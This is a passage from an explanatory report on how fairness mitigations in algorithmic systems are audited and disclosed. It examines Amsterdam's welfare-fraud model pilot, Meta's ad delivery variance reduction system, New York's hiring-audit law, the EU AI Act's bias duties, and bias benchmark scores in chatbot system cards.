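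The improvement seen in testing did not last. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The responsible city official stopped the project that November.

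The cause of the bias reversal is still unclear. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this left the cutoff too low, which would explain the excess of flags but not the change in who received them. The reversal may be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 applicants of each sex and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, or 22% more women than men. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates would run from slightly below zero to about 7 percentage points.

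The comparison also changes both the model and the applicants, because it sets the reweighted model's results on new applicants against the original model's results on earlier ones. To find out what reweighting did, the city would have to compare the two models' decisions on the same pilot applicants.

Reweighting also widened the gap between groups in how often flags were wrong, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Theorems show that several kinds of equality cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their true rates, unless prediction is perfect. They do not show that improving one kind always worsens another, and a more accurate model can improve several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically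 guaranteed.

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so the journalists designed tests for city staff to run. The staff returned counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic attributes. This took months and required trust. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were the same.

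Even so, this was much more informative than the official disclosure. The city marks Smart Check as out of use in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025. It still claims there that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. The entry contains no error rates or pilot results, so a resident who relied on it would not learn that the fairness claim had failed.

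Amsterdam has gone back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told journalists that abandoning it was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

### Housing adverts on Facebook

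The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to choose which Facebook users saw housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's case summary, the settlement required Meta to build a system to even out delivery. That system, called the Variance Reduction System, began operating in 2023.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf for chances to show the advert to people in that audience. The new system compares the people who have seen a housing advert with everyone eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the showings, the deviation is 10%, the share of showings that would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers bids to shrink the deviation. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates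 their race from surnames and postcodes.

The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that must stay within a 5% or 10% deviation. Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays and the Justice Department accepted, checks whether Meta meets them. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta met every target between May and August 2024. Among adverts with more than 1,000 showings, 95.1% were within a 10% deviation for sex (the target was 91.7%) and 85.5% for estimated race (the target was 81.0%).

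Guidehouse recalculated these percentages and got exactly the same answers as Meta, as expected, since it used totals that Meta had supplied for each advert. It also tested the calculation on artificial data and found the results sensitive to how certain Meta must be before it assigns someone a race. These checks can expose an arithmetic mistake or a fragile method, but they cannot independently confirm who saw the adverts. The targets also concern only the final distribution, so an advert that would have reached a balanced audience anyway counts as a success for the system. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that the first review had verified the company's compliance and called this "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system".

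Researchers outside the company supplied the missing comparison in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts for things such as hair products, golf and college courses, and labelled only one advert in each pair as housing, which switched on Meta's mitigation system. Each advert ran for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of black and white people and of men and women.

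All 18 adverts in the race tests deviated by more than 10% without the system. With it, all 18 came within 10%, and 15 came within 5%. The gender results needed less correction because 15 of 18 adverts were already within 5%.

The researchers did not know what distribution Meta was aiming for, so they used the average of the adverts that ran with the system on as the target. This makes the system look better, because adverts tend to lie closer to their own average than to another figure. But the adverts that ran with the system on clustered closely whatever they were selling, and it is hard to see why adverts for golf and for hair products would have such similar distributions unless the system was working.

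With the system on, an advert reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Guidehouse could not have found the increase in cost because Meta does not give it information on costs. The two adverts in each pair went to different audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected the results, although the researchers repeated every test on three audiences.

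They also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally between separate campaigns for black men, black women, white men and white women. In most tests this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so evening out delivery does not have to reduce reach. An ordinary advertiser would have trouble using this method without knowing everyone's race, but Meta could use its own estimates.

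Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers tested this with the hair-product advert, Black users received 60% to 65% of its showings without the system, 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as employment or credit, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as housing. The test covered one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the system changes who sees job and credit adverts much less than it does for housing.

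The housing targets count showings instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every advert equal weight. Using data on political adverts as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of adverts, which account for 79% of all showings. They have no evidence that Meta does this, but recommend that the reviewer check. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

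### What the law asks for

Much like the Meta settlement, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools requires a final score. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a bias audit before they use automated tools to screen candidates. Under the law and the city's rules for applying it, an independent auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary of these figures by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

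The summary includes selection rates as well as ratios, so a reader could distinguish an employer that selects 30% of both men and women from one that selects 60% of both. But an employer does not have to disclose that it used a mitigation method, what the rates were before mitigation or how many candidates received a different decision because of it. A reader could compare one year's summary with the next, but the applicants would have changed too, which could also explain a difference in the rates.

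Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to judging a system by comparing a single score with a fixed threshold, because this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. For example, if an employer selects half of its white applicants and eight of 20 Asian women, the Asian women's selection rate is 80% of the white applicants' rate. Selecting one fewer Asian woman would lower that figure to 70%. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

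Compliance with the New York law seems to have been poor at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one.

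The EU's AI Act goes further into the development process. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for likely biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Providers must also document their tests, including how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. A regulator could use these records to ask what a mitigation method changed, but the Act does not specifically require a comparison with the unmitigated model. High-risk systems must also go into a register, though Amsterdam's experience shows how little a register entry can reveal. These duties are not yet in force because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

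The Act also addresses the shortage of data on protected attributes. The 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Commission's proposed amendment of November 2025 extended this permission to other AI systems.

Two of the original conditions could hinder auditors. Providers may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, yet Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records can hide large gaps between groups. Providers must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can work out which groups gained or lost unless the provider has saved the counts of changed decisions for each group.

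Developers of general-purpose chatbots have mostly published scores for finished models. In their 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, OpenAI and Anthropic compared the models' scores on BBQ with those of earlier models. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about characteristics such as age or religion. But successive models differ in their training data and much else, so a better score does not show what any particular mitigation achieved. To show that, a developer would have to publish results for the same model with and without the mitigation, along with the questions the two versions answered differently.
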